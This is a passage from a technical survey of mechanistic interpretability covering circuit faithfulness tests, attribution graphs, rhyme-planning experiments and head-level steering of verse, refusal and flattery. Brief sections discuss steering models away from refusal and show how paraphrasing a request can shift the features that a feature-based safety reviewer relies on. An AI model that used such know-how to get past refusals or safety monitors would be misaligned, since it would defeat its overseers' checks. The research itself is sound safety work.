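The probability that the model writes "Mary" is the chance that it writes either of the two names, multiplied by the chance that it picks Mary if it does. The second factor is 0.97 at the average logit difference of 3.56. But the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so on a typical prompt the first factor is about a half, and the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names.

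The logit difference leaves out the first factor, since anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. A model that gives Mary 49% and John 1.4% has the same logit difference as one that gives them 0.049% and 0.0014%, although the second model would hardly ever write either name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on this task. This figure is presumably so far below 99.3% because it counts any other word as a mistake.

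Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage of the logit difference, because a head that boosts every name shouldn't count as part of a circuit for choosing between two. The ablation method also excludes such heads. The sentences with three unrelated names also call for a name at the end, so a head that signals "a name comes next" has nearly the same output in all of them, and replacing that output with the average preserves the signal. Miller and colleagues write that researchers should set activations to zero if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and use averages if they take that decision as given. The 26 heads explain only the choice between the two names, with the decision to output a name taken as given.

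### How the result depends on the method

Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test with other reasonable settings. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, which changes what every later component receives. Their explanation is about which heads feed which, so ablating only the individual connections that the circuit leaves out is arguably fairer. Doing so raised the median score to well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word rather than only at the positions the circuit specifies. Across the variations, scores for the same circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

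The circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives substantially higher scores. They also found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so some of its apparent accuracy comes from errors that cancel out.

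Such disagreements can arise even when a model's algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from known code. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. It has a connection that carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs in the "true" circuit therefore depends on the ablation method. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuits by one method and searched for them with another. When Miller and colleagues used the same method for both, three automatic search algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. Some of the apparent unreliability thus came from the mismatch between methods.

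Zhang and Nanda found similar effects when searching for important heads. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They first replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes John the right answer, and then restored one head at a time. They detected both negative name movers when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured the probability of "Mary". The replacement had already lowered that probability to 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03, which is only slightly more than the detection threshold of 0.027.

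The choice of corruption also changed the results. With random noise on the second "John", one of the duplicate-token heads seemed to harm performance when performance was measured by probability, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The noise also left the name movers' attention split almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every method detected all three name movers, most of which the earlier experiments had missed. All the heads detected in their main experiments belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit. The methods differed in which parts of that circuit they detected, which is a milder problem than finding different mechanisms.

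Mahale (2026) reports a larger test with a worse result in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The test varied seven choices together, including the search algorithm, the ablation method, the outcome measure and the rule for circuit size, with every option taken from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing which layers are responsible and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to a few components, mostly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

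Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they involved, disagreement fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. So the search algorithms do find something, but two analysts could still easily reach different conclusions. Standardising the outcome measure, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the original disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

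Mahale found that the circuits' agreement on which prompts they succeeded and failed on was hardly better than chance. If they were different views of a single mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures performed the same computation, but the low agreement suggests that this isn't the case here.

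Mahale's study is limited as evidence about the two-name circuit. About a third of its circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. A careful researcher would reject a circuit that performs barely above chance. Mahale also tested automatic search tools on only one model and one task. Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand and checked what individual heads do, so their evidence doesn't depend on a single search.

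### Many explanations can pass the same test

GPT-2's 32,491 connections allow $2^{32{,}491}$ subsets, so nobody can try every circuit to check whether better methods would eventually single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore used networks small enough to list the candidates.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" is true. An explanation of the network should include which method it uses and where.

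The researchers tried this from both directions. They first listed the network's circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all. For the other direction, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be implemented. A match was perfect if changing a value in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

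These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. Still, some of the explanations differ in the algorithm itself, and all of them pass the causal test perfectly. As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Choosing the simplest often still left several, because they were equally simple.

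In both the two-name task and XOR, everyone can agree on the right answer, so anyone can test a mechanistic explanation and find that it fails, as the search for bad cases did with the 26 heads. But because there are only a few possible answers, many different explanations can account for them.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. They had expected this, because computing more functions leaves a network with less spare capacity. The result suggests that richer behaviour could narrow down the explanations, if researchers can measure that behaviour. No one knows whether this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple valid explanations to disappear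 at larger scale should show why.

They also question whether uniqueness is always necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Uniqueness matters more if the explanation is meant to describe what the model is actually doing, or to predict its behavior in untested cases.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a rule for reporting such claims, borrowed from economics. Researchers should state whether their claim is causal, justify the causal reading, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. Lin and Liu list three assumptions for activation patching. The chosen components must account for every causal pathway, the patch must not activate a pathway that is normally dormant, and the outcome measure must reflect the property of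 interest. In the two-name circuit, the backup heads and the failed completeness test are evidence against the first assumption. The third holds if the claim is only about choosing between the names, but it would be much harder to defend if the outcome measure were a score of flattery.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section on these assumptions. Five of the ten treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as establishing the cause. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. A follow-up with 30 papers adds little on this point, because its two assessors worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions wouldn't appear.

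### Answers longer than one token

Almost all of the circuit literature deals with tasks whose answer is a single token, according to Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. There are exceptions, including attempts to trace a property of a whole response or to find circuits in web agents. Sun proposes two outcome measures for longer answers. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical:

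$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Let $p$ be the model's distribution, $p'$ its distribution after a patch, and $y^*$ the expected answer to prompt $x$, with $n$ tokens. Next-token patching supplies the expected answer one token at a time and adds up the changes in the model's predictions:

$$\text{NextToken}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<i})\,\|\,p'(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<i})\big)$$

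where $y^*_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. This is easy to compute exactly, and it covers the whole vocabulary instead of two chosen tokens. But it always assumes that the model has written the expected answer so far, so it measures only local effects.

Sun used it to study how Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, adds numbers of up to eight digits. The components that mattered depended on which number was longer. In some cases accuracy changed by more than 20 percentage points when the longer number came second instead of first, even though order doesn't affect a sum. The answers run to several tokens, but each sum has only one right answer.

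Joint-token patching doesn't need a right answer. It compares the probabilities of all possible $n$-token responses before and after the patch, which is the same as averaging the next-token changes over whatever the unpatched model might have written:

$$\text{JointToken}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<i} \sim p}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,p'(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

There are too many possible responses to calculate the total exactly, but a researcher can estimate it by sampling responses from the unpatched model and comparing their probabilities under the patched and unpatched models. The same samples can be reused for every component, and no judge has to read them, so this takes far less work than generating and scoring new text for each patch.

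Sun also suggests a substitute for the matched pair when there is no reference answer. The researcher runs the model once on the prompt followed by blank padding and once on the prompt followed by the model's own response, then patches activations from the first run into the second. This shows which components the model needs to produce that response.

Both measures respond to any change in the probabilities, whatever its meaning. A patch that makes a model write "Glad to help" instead of "Happy to help" could score as high as one that stops it from flattering the user.

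## Writing a rhyming couplet: tracing one word of free text

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) takes a narrower approach than Sun's, tracing what led a model to write one word in a free text. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether it selected "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, or before it began the line.

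### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which begins by replacing the MLPs with something easier to interpret. The replacement is a transcoder, a network that receives the same input as an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output using a few active features from a large dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

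$$a^{\ell} = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the running list of activations at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output, and $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. Training penalises inaccurate predictions and having many features active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

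Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model that, on its own, is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model, where their best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded the easiest predictions and those the original got wrong.

For each prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed, and by freezing the attention patterns (how much each token takes from each earlier one) at their values in the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

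Freezing attention, along with some scaling factors, also makes the arithmetic simple. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths from $s$ to $t$, and $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before $\sigma$. Each contribution $A_{s \to t}$ is an edge of the graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits.

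Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the chosen logit. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features by hand before drawing the simplified diagrams that appear in papers.

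### The rabbit couplet

When Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "rabbit", they found important features on the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these fed a feature that promotes "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the idea on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. This intervention changed the final word's probability only when they applied it at the newline.

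They then let the model rewrite the whole second line. With "rabbit" suppressed, it produced "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison as well as the rabbit. This fits a separate graph for the word "like", in which the "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons. The change in wording is the study's best evidence for planning. If the model chose its rhyme only on reaching the last word, suppressing "rabbit" at the newline should not have changed the words before it.

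Most of these experiments used one poem. For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. A poem whose first line ended in "light" continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the injection was strong enough to override the rhyme. One of the "rabbit" lines that they list as a success ends in "hare". Counting it may be reasonable, since the line still ends with the right sort of animal, but someone has to decide what counts as a success even when the target is a single word.

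The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. They don't know whether, in the other poems, the model had no plan or the transcoder lacked the right features. The injection test can't distinguish these possibilities, because a model might respond to an injected feature that it would not have activated itself.

### What there would be to trace without a rhyme

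The second line of the couplet is free text, and one intervention changed its structure as well as its ending. No experiment on choosing between Mary and John could have shown that. But because the line had to rhyme, the researchers knew which word to trace, where it would come, and which other words could have replaced it. "Rabbit" and "habit" serve the same purpose as the two names, and researchers can score an injection mostly by reading the last word.

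Suppose a model is continuing a letter and writes "I sold the house because the stairs had become too much for me". A researcher could build a graph for any of these words. The graph for "stairs" would help explain why the model wrote that word after "because the", given all the earlier text. But nothing identifies "stairs", or any other word, as the sentence's target. And as with flattery, no single token represents the sadness of the sentence.

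The model may not have planned a specific word at all. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on ordinary text to predict which token a model would write several places ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, and probes at the newline predicted it far better. Information about a specific distant word therefore seems to be available mainly when the text requires one. However, a probe trained to predict the exact word would miss a looser plan, such as ending on a regret, that many words could fulfil.

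The software has the same restriction. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building these graphs, and describe it as suited to any behaviour that can be expressed as a single next-token prediction. It can also trace the difference between two logits, but only at one position in the text.

To get past this, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a graph could end in a direction in activation space that stands for an action, such as refusing a request, instead of in a token. They note that few researchers have tried it. Before building such a graph, researchers would have to find the direction and show that it causes the refusal, which is much of what the graph was supposed to explain.

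### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that nothing leads into an error node, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In a joint review of replications, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations report that errors are often too common for researchers to follow the important circuits.

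A standard attribution graph also treats attention as frozen, so it shows what information moves from one token to another but not why. It would therefore miss how the S-inhibition heads in the two-name circuit redirect other heads' attention. Researchers have since proposed an extension that covers attention.

Long prompts are also difficult because the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the input, and the table of connections between them grows faster. Hanna and colleagues warn that the table becomes prohibitively large, which is a serious obstacle to studying an agent's trajectory.

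Finally, each graph covers one prompt, so it can trace how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how the model adds numbers in general. The joint review cites evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, somewhat like the small network that adds modulo 113. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. The transcoder can reproduce the right answers while breaking up the geometry that the model uses to compute them.

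Lindsey and colleagues think a safety audit using the method would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Looking for the plan in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so later researchers looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at one token over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at that token in a new poem. Doing this at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Gemma 2 9B, for example, wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal,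 even in models with a billion parameters. When they did it at the newline instead, though, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The position matters because the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. Altering that word's activations may be much like altering the word itself, which the model can look back at whenever it needs a rhyme, so the effect doesn't show that the model has already chosen an ending. Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test, in which they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line do prepare for the rhyme to some extent.

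Ma and Rui compared the two positions by activation patching in 14 models. Their matched pairs were first lines that differed only in the final word, such as "fright" and "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
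| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the newline clearly mattered. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger. Probes recovered rhyme information from the newline in the largest model of each of the three families, so a researcher who relied on probes would have concluded that all three used the same mechanism. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each.

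Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter standard, counting something as planning only if an internal representation causes the later word and also makes the model write a context that suits that word. The Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters, met this standard over short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activated features for "accountant", which made it write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme suited it no better than the words in their original lines did.

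This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding that the earlier words in Qwen3's lines help set up the rhyme, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have hidden any help from the earlier words.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the newline result in four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at the newline and let the model write the whole line. "Around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The intervention's effect on line endings depended on the outcome measure. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, an apparent sign of planning, but this count included lines that began with "around" and repeated it at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines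 in which the word had already appeared, the intervention lowered the count from 20 to 4.

Jacopin also replaced the newline's entire set of activations in Gemma 2 2B with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The model switched to that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. These results do not refute the finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model. Without attribution graphs for these transcoders, Jacopin had to choose features by the words they promote, which could miss planning features. The original study also did not state how strongly it steered, which made replication harder.

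The newline plan therefore exists in at least one open model, but most of the others tested seem to refer back to the rhyming word when they produce the rhyme. Two models can write equally good couplets using these different methods, and a reader could not tell from the poems which method each model used.

### The same meaning in different words

A feature-based explanation is more useful if the same features stay active when someone rephrases the prompt. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five open models, using both sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, and divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

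Replacing a single word with a synonym gave average overlaps between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the dictionary, which means roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the averages fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or about 5 to 14 features. In the worst-affected layer, the rewrite replaced about half or more of the top features in eight of the nine combinations of model and dictionary. In one example, a synonym changed the leading features from the "pathogen" sense of "culture" to the "workplace" sense. A safety reviewer who relied on those features would have blocked the original request but approved the reworded one.

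Some of this instability comes from the models. Ladner and Althoff point out that GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word paraphrases, and an accurate explanation should change when the computation does. But the choice of dictionary also matters. For single-word changes in GPT-2, the average overlap was 0.79 with transcoders and 0.37 with sparse autoencoders, though the two read from different points in each layer.

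Ladner and Althoff ranked features by how active they were, whereas an attribution graph ranks them by their influence on the output. Lindsey and colleagues give a small comparison of the two. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that the three prompts shared, 20 were active in every language, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. Graphs of the same behaviour can therefore list different causes even when most of the same features are active.

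## Verse, refusal and flattery: tracing a property of a whole response

An attribution graph has to end in a single token, but whether a response is verse depends on many tokens. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues instead score whole responses that the model has already written. Their method, generative causal mediation, patches one attention head at a time and measures how much this raises the probability of a stored poem relative to a stored piece of prose. They also apply it to refusal and flattery.

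### Two stored responses and one patched head

The method starts with a matched pair of prompts, such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?" The model answers both, and the researchers keep the answers. They then run the prose prompt again, replace one head's output with its value from the verse prompt, and calculate how probable each stored answer has become. Let $x$ be the prose prompt and $y$ its answer, let $x'$ be the verse prompt and $y'$ its answer, and let $a'$ be the activation of head $h$ on the verse prompt. The head's score is

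$$S(h) = \log p(y' \mid x;\, h \leftarrow a') - \log p(y \mid x;\, h \leftarrow a')$$

Each term takes one forward pass, because the researcher can feed in the whole existing response. The two prompts differ in a single token, so their activations line up position by position. The method works even though the two responses don't line up this way.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Run on the prose prompt | Log-probability of the poem | Log-probability of the prose | Score |
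|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −95 | −40 | −55 |
| Head A patched | −85 | −44 | −41 |
| Head B patched | −94 | −41 | −53 |

Head A contributes more to verse than head B. Even with head A patched, the model is $e^{41}$ times more likely to write the stored prose than the stored poem, so a few hundred sampled responses might well include no verse. The score still detects the difference between the heads, which is its great advantage over counting a judge's verdicts.

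Unlike the patching effect defined earlier, the score doesn't subtract the unpatched value, −55. Subtracting it would give 14 for head A and 2 for head B. The unpatched value for a given pair of prompts is the same whichever head is patched, so subtracting it would shift every head's average score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The only drawback of not subtracting it is that a score of zero no longer means that patching had no effect. Patching head B raises the value slightly, from −55 to −53, but the negative score on its own could be mistaken for a push towards prose.

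Scoring GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 50 pairs of prompts this way would take $144 \times 50 \times 2 = 14{,}400$ forward passes. By the earlier estimate, using judged samples would take at least 22 million.

### The sign of the gradient shortcut

Since the score varies smoothly with the head's activation, attribution patching, the shortcut that estimates every head's effect at once, becomes possible again. Write $S(a)$ for the score when the head has activation $a$. For a small change, a first-order expansion around the activation on the prose prompt gives

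$$S(a') - S(a) \approx \nabla_a S(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

The left side is the change in the score caused by the patch. The gradient is how fast the score changes with the activation, and the bracket is the change the patch would make to the activation. According to Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, such estimates often correlate strongly with the results of exact patching, though less so in the first and last layers.

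The first version of their paper, from February 2026, has the bracket reversed, as $a - a'$. To check the sign, suppose a head's activation is a single number, 1 on the prose prompt and 3 on the verse prompt, and raising it by 1 raises the score by 5. Patching should then raise the score by about $5 \times (3-1) = 10$. The printed formula gives −10, so ranking heads by it would put those that push hardest towards prose at the top. This is probably a misprint, because in the paper's experiments the heads chosen by the shortcut worked as well as those chosen by exact patching.

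### Steering with the chosen heads

To test the rankings, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the models, which means they altered the activations of the top-ranked heads and then let the model write freely. They used three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters (SOLAR, OLMo 2 and Qwen 1.5) and 50 pairs of prompts for each task. The refusal pairs contrast instructions for planting a flower with instructions for planting a bomb. In the flattery pairs, a user asks for a critique of a haiku they say they love or hate. The models always took the most probable next token, so each prompt had one stored response.

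The researchers altered the heads in three ways. They added the average difference between the activations on the two kinds of prompt, overwrote the activations with the average from the contrasting prompts, or trained a small edit called ReFT. They tried each method at ten strengths and on twelve fractions of the heads, from 1% to all of them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the results. A response counted as a success only if it got full marks for showing the property, staying on topic and being fluent. The judge's verdicts matched a human's 82% to 95% of the time, depending on what it was assessing.

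Exact patching and the gradient shortcut both averaged 40% success, compared with 34% for probes and 27% for heads chosen at random. Those averages include steering strengths that were too weak or too strong to be useful. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time for every combination of task and model except refusal on SOLAR.

A variant that set each head to zero, instead of patching in its value from the contrasting prompt, averaged only 26%. One likely reason is that zeroing a head can make the poem more probable if that head was suppressing verse, and a head that suppresses verse may not be able to produce it.

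The averages also hide some reversals. These are the success rates for verse:

| Steering method | Model | Heads from patching | Heads from probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the average difference | Qwen | 28% | 17% | 17% |
| Add the average difference | OLMo | 34% | 12% | 11% |
| Add the average difference | SOLAR | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Overwrite with the average | Qwen | 20% | 45% | 10% |
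| Overwrite with the average | OLMo | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| Overwrite with the average | SOLAR | 13% | 33% | 5% |

Both halves of the table rank the heads in the same way and differ only in what the researchers did to the heads. If patching had simply found the heads that produce verse in Qwen, it would be odd for the probes' heads to work more than twice as well under overwriting. Probes beat both exact patching and the shortcut in five of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. The choice of steering method may matter less for some behaviours. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) extended activation patching to several tokens and found that, for refusal, different steering methods applied at the same layer use functionally interchangeable circuits.

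Successful steering is also weak evidence that the chosen heads are the mechanism if steering other heads would have worked just as well. For flattery, steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. On some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a select few. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that such simple contrasts may not require precise targeting, but they expect precision to matter more for finer concepts or for several concepts at once.

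They also tried their best settings on new kinds of prompts. The success rate was 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse, and 10% to 30% for flattery.

The design of the flattery task may explain that last result. The two prompts differ only in whether the user loves or hates the haiku. A flattering model agrees with the user both times, praising the haiku in one case and criticising it in the other. According to the paper's own causal diagram, the heads that carry this difference carry the user's opinion. Steering them may therefore make the model respond as if the user hated the haiku. The response will contain more criticism, which is what the judge was told to look for, but the model may be just as likely to agree with the user as before. The refusal task has a similar ambiguity. Heads that differ between the bomb and flower prompts may detect that a request is harmful without affecting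 how the model declines it.

### What two fixed texts leave out

A researcher who asks about verse in general wants to know how a patch changes the total probability of all verse relative to all prose:

$$\log \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{verse}} p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y \in \text{prose}} p(y \mid x)}$$

Generative causal mediation replaces each of these sums with one of its terms. Suppose a model would write one poem about a river with probability 1%, another about a clock with probability 1%, and prose otherwise. A patch that raises the river poem to 2% and lowers the clock poem to zero leaves the total probability of verse at 2%. But if the river poem is the stored one, the score rises by $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

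Averaging over 50 questions should cancel out the quirks of individual poems, but not habits that all 50 poems share, such as a favourite opening word. A head that promotes such a habit will look like a head for verse. Sun's joint-token patching averages over many sampled responses, so it doesn't depend on one text, but it can't distinguish a change of form from a change of wording.

Length causes another problem, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose a patch slightly damages the model and lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The log-probability of a 300-token prose answer falls by 3 and that of a 100-token poem falls by 1, so the score rises by 2. This matches head B's gain in the example above, even though the patch has no specific effect on verse.

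Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would remove this effect, but the few tokens that determine whether the answer is verse would then count for little in an average over hundreds. Those few are probably near the beginning, because once the opening lines of the stored poem are in context, the model is likely to predict more verse whatever the patched head does. A head that helps to sustain the form over a long poem might therefore get a low score.

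The method also needs an opposite for every property. Prose is a natural opposite for verse, but the opposite of flattery could be harsh criticism, a neutral description or a refusal to give an opinion, and each choice might lead to different heads. Choosing two texts to compare also closes the output space again. The texts are long and the model wrote them, but only two answers count, as with Mary and John.

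This is a reasonable way to search as long as a test on free text follows. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran such a test, but on groups of heads at chosen strengths, so it can't confirm the score of any single head.

A head may change a probability without changing the model's behaviour. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) treats these as separate questions and also tests what the model writes. People labelled responses to safety prompts from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as refusals or not, without knowing which intervention had produced them. The unaltered model refused in all 33 of its labelled responses, compared with 32 out of 33 after an intervention on a single head and 30 after an intervention on five heads in the same layer. Neither drop is statistically significant, but with so few responses, the single head could still cause a drop of up to about 15 percentage points. The paper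 concludes that control of refusal in Phi is spread across layers.

### Choosing heads together

Generative causal mediation scores heads individually and then steers the highest-scoring ones as a group. This works well if their effects add up, but *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that they often don't. In GPT-2 small, patching two heads together could change the outcome by noticeably more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

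They instead search for the whole group at once. Each component gets a dial between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (replace its activation completely), and gradient descent adjusts all the dials together to maximise the outcome measure. A penalty that grows during the search pushes each dial towards 0 or 1, and most end up at 0.

The target is a number that the researcher fixes in advance, often a comparison of two continuations. In one of their tests, on gender bias, the prompt is "The technician told the customer that she". The model could continue with "could pay with cash", which makes the customer the woman, or "had completed the repair", which makes the technician the woman. They take the ratio of the second continuation's probability to the first's and measure its proportional change when they patch in activations from a prompt with "he" instead of "she".

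In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the 10% of attention heads with the largest individual effects raised this ratio by 45% on one dataset. Patching the top 40% raised it by only 37%, so adding more heads that looked important individually weakened the total effect. The joint search raised the ratio by only 37% with 10% of the heads, but more than tripled it with 40%. The two methods were much closer in GPT-2 medium, where patching 10% of the heads raised the ratio by 20% with the joint search and 19% with individual ranking.

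These continuations are several words long, and Yan and colleagues average the tokens' probabilities instead of multiplying them. This keeps long continuations from getting tiny scores, but it can hide an implausible word. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, and two with 0.9 and 0.001 average 0.45, although the model is a hundred times less likely to write the second pair. As in the verse experiments, the result concerns particular texts chosen beforehand. Yan and colleagues list the need for a single preset target as a limitation of their method.

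### From a response back to the prompt

Other researchers trace a whole response back to the words of the prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, ask how much less probable a response would be if one word of the prompt were unknown. For the prompt token $x_i$ and the fixed response $y$, they calculate

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{i \to w})}$$

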